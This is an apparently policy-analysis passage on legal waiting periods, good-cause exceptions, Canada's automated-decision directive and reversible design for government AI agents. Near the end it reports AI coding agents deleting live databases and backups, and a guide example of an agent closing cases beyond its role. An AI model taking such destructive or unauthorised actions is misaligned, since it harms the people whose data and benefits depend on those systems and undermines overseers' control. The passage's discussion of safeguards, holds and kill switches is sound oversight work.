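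Of the six waiting periods, only the Computer Matching Act's depends on whether a computer was used. The other five depend on the legal form of the decision, and none of the six depends on how fast an agency acts. As a result, many actions that an AI agent could carry out in bulk have no general statutory waiting period. Government-wide grant rules require written notice of a termination but set no minimum period before it takes effect, which is why the humanities grants could end on the day the emails arrived. Agencies can usually end contracts for the government's convenience on similar terms. No general waiting period applied when officials terminated foreign students' records or marked living immigrants as dead in Social Security's files. An agency can also use software to choose whom to audit, inspect or arrest without telling those people first.

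Deleting government records is a partial exception. The National Archives must approve their disposal in advance, but an agent with access to the files could delete them before anyone checked for approval.

The Constitution fills some of these gaps. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because the recipient might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because a person who later won could collect back payments. Protection therefore varies by program and is weakest for discretionary funding that nobody has a legal right to receive.

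Waiting periods depend on the legal form of an action, so an agency can sometimes avoid one by choosing a different form. The probationary employees dismissed in February 2025 complained that agencies had done this. If agencies had instead given them 60 days' layoff notice on February 14, the court orders of March 13 would have arrived a month before anyone lost a paycheck, though the Supreme Court would still have blocked one of those orders a week before the notice period ended.

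## Good-cause and emergency exceptions to required delay

Most laws that impose a waiting period also let officials shorten or waive it for an adequate reason, so an agency can sometimes skip the wait without changing the form of its decision. Any new waiting period for automated action would need a similar exception, since some actions cannot safely wait. But if the exception were too broad, agencies could avoid the wait whenever it was inconvenient.

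The Administrative Procedure Act contains two good-cause exceptions. Section 553(b) lets an agency issue a regulation without first proposing it and inviting public comment if the agency finds that those steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Section 553(d) lets it skip the 30-day wait before a regulation takes effect if it shows "good cause", which the Act does not define. In either case, the agency must publish its reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), some courts accept weaker reasons for skipping the 30 days because that period gives people time to prepare for a regulation rather than a chance to influence it. Agencies often give the same reason for using both exceptions, and courts frequently treat the two together.

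The Congressional Review Act uses the good-cause wording of section 553(b). An agency that meets that standard can also put a major regulation into effect before the usual 60-day wait ends, so a single finding can remove the comment period and both waiting periods.

The exception for layoffs is narrower. The president can shorten the notice period for a particular layoff by up to half, and only if circumstances that were not reasonably foreseeable make this necessary. In practice, the agency head asks the Office of Personnel Management for permission.

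### What courts accept

Courts treat the exception to the public comment requirement as an emergency procedure and read it narrowly. Comment is "unnecessary" if the change is minor or technical, or if the law leaves the agency no choice. For the other two grounds, the agency usually needs evidence that delay would cause serious harm. In 1995 a court let the Federal Aviation Administration skip comment on safety rules for helicopter tours in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Courts have rejected claims of urgency from agencies that had waited six to eight months before acting. Ordinary compliance costs do not justify skipping comment either, because nearly every regulation imposes some.

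A staff shortage does not normally count as good cause, but it can help an agency's case. In 1984 a court excused an agency that had only three full-time employees to write several complicated regulations by a deadline set by Congress. An agency that uses AI to draft regulations and sort comments would find that argument harder to make.

Agencies can also skip public comment if announcing a rule would cause the harm it is meant to prevent. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts accepted that advance notice of a price freeze would set off a rush to raise prices. They have since demanded evidence that people could and would react this way, because almost any proposed restriction gives someone a reason to act before it begins.

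The judges disagreed about such evidence in the D.C. Circuit's *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025). On September 29, 2025, the agency, which regulates trucking, barred most drivers who live in the United States but are legally domiciled abroad from getting or renewing commercial licenses. The rule threatened to push nearly 200,000 drivers out of the trade, according to CCJ's *FMCSA's non-domiciled CDL rule in limbo after court grants emergency stay motion* (2025). The agency skipped public comment because it thought the drivers were dangerous and would rush to get licenses if given notice.

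The court paused the rule on November 10, 42 days after publication, and three days later suspended it while the case continued. The majority noted that these drivers held about 5 percent of commercial licenses but accounted for only about 0.2 percent of fatal crashes, and that the agency had admitted it lacked good evidence linking a driver's domicile to safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, pointing out that the number of new licenses had nearly doubled in the month before an earlier tightening of the rules, and that states cannot check driving records held abroad. She also objected that the 0.2 percent came from five crashes the agency had given only as examples. But if these drivers had fatal crashes in proportion to their licenses, there would have been about 120 that year, and the agency would have had to leave out more than 100 of them. The majority did not discuss the predicted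 rush for licenses, which would matter much less if these drivers were no more dangerous than others.

### When the claimed cause fails

A court that rejects an agency's reasons for skipping comment usually strikes down the regulation. The agency can often avoid this by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately but invites comments, and then replacing it with a final rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court held that comments taken after an interim rule could satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act. Once the final rule is out, courts may also dismiss a challenge to the interim rule as moot.

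*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes two such cases. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency issued interim rules that postponed pollution deadlines for oil and gas producers and for steel plants. Environmental groups sued over both rules, but the agency issued final versions in December, and no court decided whether it had good cause. In the steel case, the D.C. Circuit said it "could provide no meaningful relief" even if the agency had lacked good cause.

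| Interim rule | Published | Final rule published | Days between | Challenge to the interim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel plant deadlines | July 3, 2025 | December 3, 2025 | 153 | Dismissed as moot in July 2026 |
| Oil and gas deadlines | July 31, 2025 | December 3, 2025 | 125 | Dismissed as moot in December 2025 |
| Truck licenses | September 29, 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 137 | Court suspended the rule in November 2025; case on hold since February |

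The truck drivers got help because the court acted before the agency finished its final rule. They are now challenging the final rule, and the court has put the first case on hold until it decides the second, according to a June brief (Congressional Hispanic Caucus, 2026).

### How often agencies skip comment

Agencies often issue regulations without first proposing them for public comment. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies published no proposal for about 35 percent of major regulations and 44 percent of minor ones between 2003 and 2010. They cited good cause for 77 percent of those major regulations and 61 percent of those minor ones, or about 27 percent of all regulations in each group. For the rest of the regulations without proposals, they relied on other exceptions, such as those for grants and military affairs.

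GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers January 2013 to January 2025, when agencies issued 1,177 major regulations. About 10 percent of these (116) were interim final rules with no earlier proposal. In an earlier period, interim final rules made up roughly 15 percent of major regulations. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules, and half of those 82 responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. Agencies almost always invited comments after issuing the interim rules, but 64 of the 116 had no final version that took the comments into account.

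The most recent figures cover only six agencies. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a report from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that these agencies issued roughly 600 regulations in the first half-year of the second Trump administration, 182 of them without public comment. That is about 30 percent, no higher than the government-wide rate from 2003 to 2010, though the mix of agencies is different. The administration's stated reasons for skipping comment have changed more clearly than the rate.

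### The April 2025 memorandum

On April 9, 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal unlawful regulations without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it (White House, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*). His memorandum listed ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to use in finding such regulations. Trump reasoned that keeping a plainly unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary if a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. The White House budget office went further in an October memorandum, telling agencies to judge whether a regulation was unlawful by their own current view. It also set a target of 28 days for its own review of repeals, or 14 days for simpler ones, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025).

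The argument is strongest if the law leaves only one option, because comments could not change the result. In early 2026 the D.C. Circuit excused an agency's thin explanation for changing its position because the judges agreed with its new reading of the law, which left it no discretion. But an agency usually has choices, such as repealing only part of a regulation, and its reading of the law may be wrong. In 1982 the same court held that the public should be able to comment on whether a regulation is defective. In *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules*, even the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favors deregulation, warned agencies to use the exception only rarely.

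By August 2026 few agencies had used the memorandum's argument, so courts had not directly tested it, but they had mostly ruled against similar shortcuts. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts held that agencies could not justify a pause on wind energy permits merely by saying that the president had ordered it. In 2026 a court in Washington struck down parts of a rule on immigration appeals that the Justice Department had called a matter of internal procedure and foreign affairs. Courts disagreed about a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas. One judge struck it down in June, partly because the government had skipped public comment, but another court had earlier upheld it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

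The memorandum's approach would matter much more if software chose the regulations. DOGE planned to have an AI tool examine about 200,000 federal regulations and mark roughly half for deletion, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. FedScoop reports that the department planned to have its staff make the final decisions after lawyers reviewed the tool's suggestions. If the department skipped public comment, those staff and lawyers would be the only people able to catch a misreading before the repeal took effect.

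### Emergency powers

Presidents can also act quickly by declaring an emergency. Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers have been tolerable because emergencies were rare and temporary, but that AI may let foreign adversaries cheaply and continually attack power grids and banks. In one hypothetical, the president responds to such an attack by ordering automated surveillance of networks and financial transactions. The attack ends within 48 hours, but the surveillance continues. Congress cannot react in time, secrecy hides the details, and judges defer to the president on national security. The government's own AI might also determine what counts as a threat.

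More than 40 national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein gave the lecture in October 2025. By law an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but repeated renewals can make it permanent even without AI. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

Courts have been less deferential than Rozenshtein suggests. The lecture gave Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law Trump had relied on does not authorize tariffs. The Court did not decide whether there was an emergency, so a future president could still declare one and use the powers the law does grant. The ruling came about a year after importers began paying the tariffs.

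The problem of timing was sharper under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. In March 2025 Trump invoked it against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, and the government flew more than 130 people to El Salvador the next day. Planes were already in the air when a judge ordered them to return. In April the government was about to deport more Venezuelans from Texas when the Supreme Court blocked it overnight. The Court then held in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025) that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to object, was inadequate. The second group's lawyers got a court order in time because they learned of the plan before the planes left. People subject to the secret surveillance Rozenshtein describes would not know they had anything to challenge.

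A president may be able to grant exemptions without declaring an emergency. The Clean Air Act lets presidents exempt polluters for two years if the technology needed to comply is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. Trump was the first to use this power. In October 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, would not face significant immediate difficulty in meeting new standards. In November Trump exempted all of them, saying that the standards depended on unproven technology. The exemptions remained in force while environmental groups challenged them, and the government argued that courts had little power to review them.

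### Designs for a narrower exception

A closed list of triggers would replace broad terms such as "the public interest" with specific events, as the Computer Matching Act's exception for public health or safety already does. If a 30-day wait with the Administrative Procedure Act's wording had applied to the humanities grants, officials could have claimed that more spending on DEI was contrary to the public interest. A list limited to health and safety would have left them no plausible excuse, and the grants would have continued until about May 2, 2025, the day after the first lawsuit. But the list would not have stopped the truck license rule, because the agency claimed a danger to safety.

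Certification by someone outside the agency would have worked better in the truck case. A certifier who asked for evidence of danger would have found that the agency admitted having little, and could have refused before any driver lost a license. But an office that answers to the White House is unlikely to resist White House pressure to act quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, for example, already approves shorter layoff notice, but in 2025 it also unlawfully directed the dismissal of probationary employees.

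The Congressional Research Service describes a bill under which an interim rule would expire after 180 days unless the agency began the normal process. This could have ended some of the 64 interim rules that agencies never finalized. It would not have affected the three rules in the table, because each was finalized within 153 days. A 180-day limit is far too long for automated decisions. At 1,000 cases a day, the benefits agency in the earlier example would handle 180,000 cases before the rule expired. A limit closer to the 14 days of a temporary restraining order would reduce that to about 14,000, but it would help only if someone else had to approve an extension.

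A duty to reverse would require the agency to undo its action if a court rejected its reasons. In the steel case, the judges would have had to decide whether the agency had good cause even after the final rule came out, and the plants might have lost the extra time they had gained. Nobody could recover the pollution already released. The duty would have helped the truck drivers more. After the court suspended the rule, an agency official told states they were "not prohibited" from issuing licenses under the old rules (Thomas, 2025). A duty to reverse could have required the states to reopen every application they had refused in the previous 42 days, including renewals like that of Jorge Rivera Lujan, who had held a license for 11 years.

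Accepting comments after acting is the weakest of these safeguards if the action stays in force while people object. The truck agency accepted comments until November 28, 60 days after it changed the rules, but commenting alone would not have let anyone keep driving. A direct final rule is a better model because the agency announces the action, invites comments, and withdraws it if anyone raises a serious objection before it takes effect. A similar process could have let humanities grantees halt their own cancellations by replying to the email.

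But the agency must not be the only judge of which objections count. GAO found that agencies had withdrawn none of the 12 major direct final rules it reviewed. The Biden administration issued a direct final rule on gas stoves and other cooking appliances despite considerable public controversy, and in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled for states that had challenged it.

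## Canada's directive on automated decisions and its impact levels

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions bases its safeguards on how much harm a system could do and, in part, on how hard that harm would be to reverse, whereas a good-cause exception depends on how urgently an agency needs to act. Departments assign each system one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards.

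The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government administration, issues the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and its Secretariat maintains the directive. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, traces it to a 2017 paper by Michael Karlin, a Secretariat employee. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, and to older systems they have significantly modified.

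The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat must review the directive every two years. The third review expanded the directive's scope in 2023. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed further changes and invited comments until January 2025. At least some of these changes have taken effect. For example, departments must now approve each assessment when they update it, which the 2023 text did not require.

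### Which systems the directive covers

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions must follow the directive. It covers any system that makes, or helps an official make, a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that produce fraud scores or summarize an applicant's file for an official to read before deciding. It also includes software that does not use AI and pilots that affect real people. The directive's scope is much broader than that of the US Computer Matching Act.

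The most important exclusion is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays several benefits. Its own statute puts it outside the directive. The armed forces and national security systems are also outside it, although the Secretariat encourages departments that use national security systems for administrative decisions to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can.

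Systems that only apply formulas or clear criteria from the law are also exempt, because they do not replace anyone's judgment. This spares departments from assessing a simple age check, but a legal formula can still do harm. A Canadian version of Universal Credit's flawed formula might not have needed an assessment. Robodebt's averaging should have needed one under such a rule, since no law told officials to average people's income. But officials who believed the law allowed averaging could have exempted it as a routine calculation.

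A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception. The request must explain why the department cannot comply, and two senior officials in the department must approve it before it goes to the board.

### The four levels

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes impact levels partly by how long a decision's effects usually last and how easily someone can reverse them. The table combines those descriptions and the main 2023 requirements with the score ranges from the Secretariat's October 2025 guidance.

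| Level | Score | Usual effects | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head, its top civil servant |
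| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

These descriptions pair each degree of reversibility with a duration, so some harms don't fit easily into one level. A wrongful week in detention is brief but irreversible, while a false death record can last for years even though the agency could correct its own file in minutes.

The descriptions also refer to the effects that decisions will "often" have. In the earlier benefits example, a department that looked only at the usual case might call the effects reversible and overlook the minority for whom a late payment isn't enough to undo the harm.

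The 2024 proposal kept reversibility but made it less prominent. At Level I, the effects would be "easily reversible and brief", but the description would also cover the kinds of people affected, the technology and the sensitivity of the data. In the October 2025 guidance, levels likewise vary with how long a decision's effects last and how reversible they are, but also with the system's context and the risks of its data.

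### How a questionnaire sets the level

Departments determine a system's impact level by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry 55 points, and those about the impact on people and the environment carry 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

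Irreversible effects alone can't put a system in the top two levels, because reversibility accounts for only a small part of the score. It shares the 52 impact points with duration, rights, health, income and several other subjects. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and type of decision but nothing anywhere else would have 60 points, or 36 percent, which is Level II. It would need another 27 points from the other four areas to reach Level III. A real system with such severe effects would probably score many of those points, for example by using sensitive personal data.

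A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For questions about risk, this means that a department that has never studied whether people recover from its mistakes could get a lower impact level than one that has found that they do not.

### How a system can drop a level

The assessment has another 41 questions about what the department is doing to manage the risks. In the October 2025 version, they are worth up to 75 points. The department earns points for measures such as consulting people, checking the quality of its data, protecting privacy and giving people a way to appeal. It can take 15 percent off its risk score only if it earns at least 80 percent of the available points.

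Suppose a system for stopping benefit payments has a risk score of 95. That is 56 percent of the maximum, so the system is at Level III and an official must make each final decision. If the department earns 62 points for managing the risks, it can deduct 14.25 from the risk score. The remaining 80.75 points are 48 percent of the maximum, which is Level II. The software may then stop payments on its own, even though the effects of losing a payment are no easier to reverse.

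The deduction lowers a qualifying system from Level III to Level II if its risk score is from 87 to 99. A qualifying system stays at Level IV only if its score is about 150 or more, which makes that level hard to reach.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments that carrying out the safeguards prescribed for a level does not change the level. For example, having an official make the final decisions does not move a system from Level III to Level II; only a new assessment can do that. But departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and the second result determines the level. A department whose system is first assessed at Level III could add enough other measures to earn the deduction, then launch the system at Level II without a human making the final decisions.

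There is a reasonable case for the deduction, since it gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early and human involvement can be a weak safeguard anyway, as in Michigan's unemployment fraud cases. A system with accurate data and a quick appeal might harm fewer people than a careless one whose results an official approves without reading. But the points are interchangeable, so a department can use credit for protecting privacy to offset the risk of wrongly ending someone's benefits. A better rule would always require a human decision where mistakes do lasting harm and let the deduction relax only the other requirements.

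### Notice, explanation and human involvement

The 2023 text requires no notice at Level I. At Level II and above, a department must state in plain language, wherever it offers the service, that software makes or helps make the decision. At Levels III and IV, it must also publish a description of how the system works and of its training data, along with the results of any reviews or audits.

This notice differs from the kind that starts a waiting period. A sentence on a website saying that the department uses software to assess claims doesn't warn people that their own payments will stop next month. At the highest impact levels, the department must also explain its reasons to anyone it refuses a benefit or service, but it can send the explanation with the decision, which is too late to serve as a warning.

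Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes an addition that would require the ways of doing so to be timely, effective and easy to access. The addition would not require departments to suspend a decision while someone challenges it, so a person could miss a month's rent even if the appeal is quick.

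At Levels III and IV, people must be able to intervene at specific points in the process as well as make the final decision. The directive does not set a minimum time for reviewing a case or require the official to read the file. It does require training, which at Level IV must be recurring, and the department must be able to verify that staff have completed it. Training might help an official recognize a doubtful result, but it won't help much if the official has too many cases to examine each one carefully. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a September 2025 report by the European Union's data protection supervisor on flawed assumptions about human oversight.

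The 2024 proposal would strengthen the requirements at the lower impact levels. Departments would have to give notice at Level I, and a senior official would have to approve systems at Levels I and II. Staff could override the software's decisions and would receive an alert when it produced undesirable results. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. If they did this promptly, they might notice a mass error before a court did.

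The proposal also drops a requirement to plan for times when the automated system is unavailable, because the government's security policy already covers this. Such plans matter for any rule that lets someone halt the software, because a benefits agency with no manual backup could not pay people during a halt.

### Safeguards before launch, but no waiting period

A department must publish the assessment, complete any peer review and obtain any necessary approval before it puts a system into operation. These steps can delay a launch, but the directive sets no minimum period between publication and launch, so a department could start using a system the day after it publishes the assessment.

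Once the system is running, the directive doesn't require any delay between a decision and its effect. It also doesn't limit how many cases the software can handle each day, although the Secretariat suggests reviewing high-volume systems more often. In terms of the earlier model, the directive takes into account how much of the harm would be permanent, but its safeguards mostly reduce the share of decisions that are wrong. Having a human make the final decision may also slow the system down. The directive gives the courts no extra time to stop an unlawful program that goes ahead despite these safeguards.

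The humanities grant cancellations show that requiring human involvement can achieve little by itself. A rule like Canada's would probably have covered the process, because officials used ChatGPT's assessments to decide which grants to cancel. But two people, Fox and Cavanaugh, made the final choices without reading the applications. The head of the agency would have been responsible for Level III approval, and DOGE had already overruled the acting chair. Publishing an assessment first might have helped more, since it could have alerted the grantees before their funding ended. The amount of warning would have depended on how long officials waited after publishing it.

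The directive also gives each system a single impact level, which covers every action the system takes. This works well enough for software that does one job, such as assessing visa applications, but less well for an AI agent that does many. An agent in a benefits office might draft letters, correct addresses, suspend payments and delete old files. If the department gives the agent a low level because most of its work is harmless, the agent could delete files without adequate checks. If it gives the agent a high level because of the deletions, officials might have to approve many trivial decisions. The department could divide the agent's work into separate systems and assess each one, but the directive doesn't require it to grade individual actions by how hard they are to undo.

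### Compliance and criticism

Departments must publish their assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. Published assessments include ones for a mental health benefit for veterans and for the recognition of vaccination certificates in ArriveCAN, an app that travelers used during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Another published assessment covers a machine-learning model that helps sort work on Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it a risk score of 30 and put it at Level I, with no peer review and no notice. The department prioritizes active claims, and officers recalculate a claim if the person asks about the file. That safeguard depends on people knowing to ask, but at Level I the department did not have to tell them that software was involved. The 2024 proposal to require notice at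 every level would help.

Published figures make it hard to judge how many departments comply. Mabkhout reports that the government's first public AI register lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. But the register includes systems that departments are only considering, and many uses of AI do not involve decisions about people, so most of the 400 may not need an assessment. Departments also assess their own systems, and a mistaken or overly generous assessment can place a system at Level I, where no independent expert has to examine it.

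In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat aimed to increase and verify compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department confirm in writing, before launch, that a system meets the requirements, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The 2023 text included neither step. That text required departments to publish information on how well their systems work, but the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* still listed guidance on this as forthcoming during the consultation, more than five years after the directive took effect.

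Changes to the questionnaire make it harder to compare systems over time, because the same score can mean different things in different years. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the officials in charge call the questionnaire a work in progress and have changed its questions and scoring. The version in use in 2024 had 51 questions about risk, and the next version had 65. Frequent revision is still sensible when the technology changes quickly.

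AIGS Canada, an AI governance and safety group, wants much stricter rules for advanced systems. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It compares these safeguards to those in nuclear power and aviation. They would be excessive for a program that sorts routine claims, but less so for one that could wrongly stop payments to thousands of people in a day. Continuous monitoring could also catch errors that a questionnaire before launch would miss because they appear only once the system handles real cases.

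The directive's legal status also limits what people can do if a department ignores it. Mabkhout explains that Canadian law generally treats such directives as internal rules. Officials who break them may face administrative consequences, but the rules don't give the public any enforceable rights. Someone challenging a decision in court can rely on other law, such as the duty to act fairly, and the court may still consider the directive, but by then the decision has usually taken effect. The government can also amend a directive more easily than a regulation, which lets it keep up with new technology but also weaken the safeguards quickly.

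### The American and European rules

The closest US equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It has a single category of "high-impact" AI instead of four levels. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The requirements do not become stricter when the effects are harder to reverse.

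An agency's own chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second reason can be abused in the same way as a broad good-cause exception, because an agency in a hurry can describe almost any safeguard as an obstacle. Canadian departments must at least take their requests to a board that serves the whole government.

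Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to build it so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output and stop it safely. The 2023 text of Canada's directive requires a human decision at the top two impact levels but doesn't specifically require a way to stop the software. Article 27 of the EU act also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use many kinds of high-risk AI.

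Neither M-25-21 nor Article 14 requires an agency to wait between making a decision and putting it into effect. Someone with a stop control can halt a system faster than any court could, but only if they notice the problem and are willing to use the control. In the earlier benefits example, the agency would make another 100 wrong decisions each day until someone stopped the system.

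## Designing government software so that its actions can be reversed

A stop control prevents further mistakes but doesn't undo earlier ones. To reverse those, an agency needs to know what each record contained before the change, whom it told about the change, and which later decisions relied on the new version. Software can track all this if the agency designs it to. It can also delay an action so that people have time to object before it takes effect.

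Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to review a benefit program. The agent proposes ending $900 monthly benefits for 100,000 people and is wrong in 5 percent of cases. If the agency ends all of these benefits at once, 5,000 eligible people lose them.

### Keeping the old records

In a simple benefits database, each recipient has one row in a table, which holds their name, address, monthly amount and so on. Erasing the row destroys the information the agency would need to restart the payment. With soft deletion, the software keeps the row and changes a field in it from "active" to "ended". The payment program skips rows marked "ended", so the benefit stops, but an official can restart it by changing the field back. Every other program that reads the table must also check this field, or it will treat closed cases as open.

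Soft deletion does not help if the agent overwrites something. If it cuts a benefit from $900 to $400, the row shows $400 and the old amount is gone. An append-only history solves this problem, because the software never alters an entry and only adds new ones, much as a bank statement gains a line for every deposit and withdrawal. One recipient's history might look like this:

| Entry | Date | Change | Made by |
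|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 5 | Benefit opened at $900 a month | Caseworker |
| 2 | March 2 | Benefit ended | AI agent, job 17 |
| 3 | March 9 | New address | Recipient |
| 4 | March 20 | Entry 2 reversed, benefit restored | Reviewer |

The software works out the current state by reading the entries in order. It can rebuild the record as it stood on March 1 by stopping after entry 1. Entry 4 restores the benefit and keeps the new address. Restoring a backup from March 1 would also bring back the benefit but would lose the address. The job number lets the agency find every change the agent made in that run and reverse the wrong ones. The agency would rarely want to reverse them all, because that would also restart 95,000 benefits it was right to end, at a cost of $85.5 million a month.

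Backups are still necessary in case equipment fails, but they are a poor defense against an agent with too much access. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). It also deleted the backups of the company, a startup called PocketOS (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). In July, Antipov (2026) described in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* how the AI model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data.

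Both agents had permission to erase live data. An agent that reviews benefits does not need that permission. The agency can limit it to adding entries to the history and leave permanent erasure to a separate program that the agent cannot run.

### Effects outside the database

Ending a benefit often triggers other actions. The software might calculate that the person was overpaid in the past, record a debt and send it to a collector. Restoring the agency's database would not recall the debt. The agency needs a compensating action, a later step that offsets an earlier one it can't erase. It can withdraw the debt from the collector, pay the missed benefits and send a letter correcting the original notice.

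Programmers call a chain of steps with matching compensating actions a saga, a term from a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. If something goes wrong, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. In the benefits case, the software should recall the debt from the collector, cancel it, and only then restart the payments. If it restarted the payments sooner, the first one could go toward a debt the person never owed.

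Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether software can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. An agency could sort its own actions the same way before it lets an agent run. It can restart a payment it has stopped, but it can only partly make up for telling an employer that someone is under investigation, and it can't take back a list of names it has published.

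### Holding and staging the 100,000 decisions

A queue lets the agency cancel an action before it causes a loss that would need compensation. To end a benefit, the AI agent places a request in the queue with a release time 14 days away, and the software notifies the recipient. A separate program carries out the request on the 14th day unless someone has canceled it. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the payment system.

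*Cordon* (2026) proposes a related design for AI agents. The design holds outside effects, such as messages, until software has checked the whole task. This check can catch an agent that exceeds its authority or breaks a rule, but it can't replace the 14 days, because a recipient who knows that a wage record is wrong needs time to say so.

The agency can also release the list in stages. If it starts with a random batch of 1,000, about 50 of those people are eligible and would lose their benefits without a hold. With a 14-day hold, if a fifth of the 50 complain, the agency receives ten justified complaints before anyone in the batch loses a payment and before the next batch begins. If the software pauses the program after five justified complaints about a batch, and staff then review everyone in it and catch every mistake, no eligible person loses a benefit.

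The result is much worse if few people complain. The table assumes further batches of 10,000 and 89,000, each with its own 14-day hold and the same pausing rule.

| Share of wrongly selected people who complain | Complaints, batch of 1,000 | Complaints, batch of 10,000 | Complaints, batch of 89,000 | Eligible people who lose benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10, program pauses | – | – | 0 |
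| 2% | 1 | 10, program pauses | – | 49 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 1 | 9, program pauses | 549 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

These figures are averages. Even if each wrongly selected person has a one-in-five chance of complaining, there is about a 2 percent chance that fewer than five of the first 50 will complain. People whose benefits the agency was right to end will complain too. If 2 percent of the other 950 do, staff will have to investigate 29 complaints to find the ten justified ones.

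Very low complaint rates are plausible. Many people in the Robodebt and Michigan programs never saw the notice or did not understand it, and people who are ill or afraid of the government may not complain even if they understand it. The agency should therefore not rely on complaints alone. If staff investigate a random 100 of the first 1,000 cases, they will find about five mistakes on average, and the chance that they find none is less than 1 percent. At half an hour a case, this would take 50 hours, which seems like little work for a check that does not depend on complaints.

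Staging also gives the courts more time. If the agency sends notices to the first batch on day 0 and to the second on day 14, only 1,000 benefits will have ended when a court rules on day 20, instead of 100,000. But the whole schedule takes only 42 days. A court that needed 114 days, as in the humanities grants case, would rule after every benefit had ended, unless a complaint or a check had paused the program first. Staff could also find every case factually correct and let the program continue even if the agency has no legal power to end the benefits.

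### Stopping within seconds

An automatic stop pauses the queue when a measurement reaches a limit the agency set in advance, such as the five justified complaints above. In an example from the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an agent that should only draft replies to clients starts triggering case closures during a busy period. Software pauses the agent and alerts staff, who reopen the cases using a step they tested beforehand. The guide also calls for a "kill switch" outside the agent. In the benefits program, the switch should stop the agent's closures but leave payments running.

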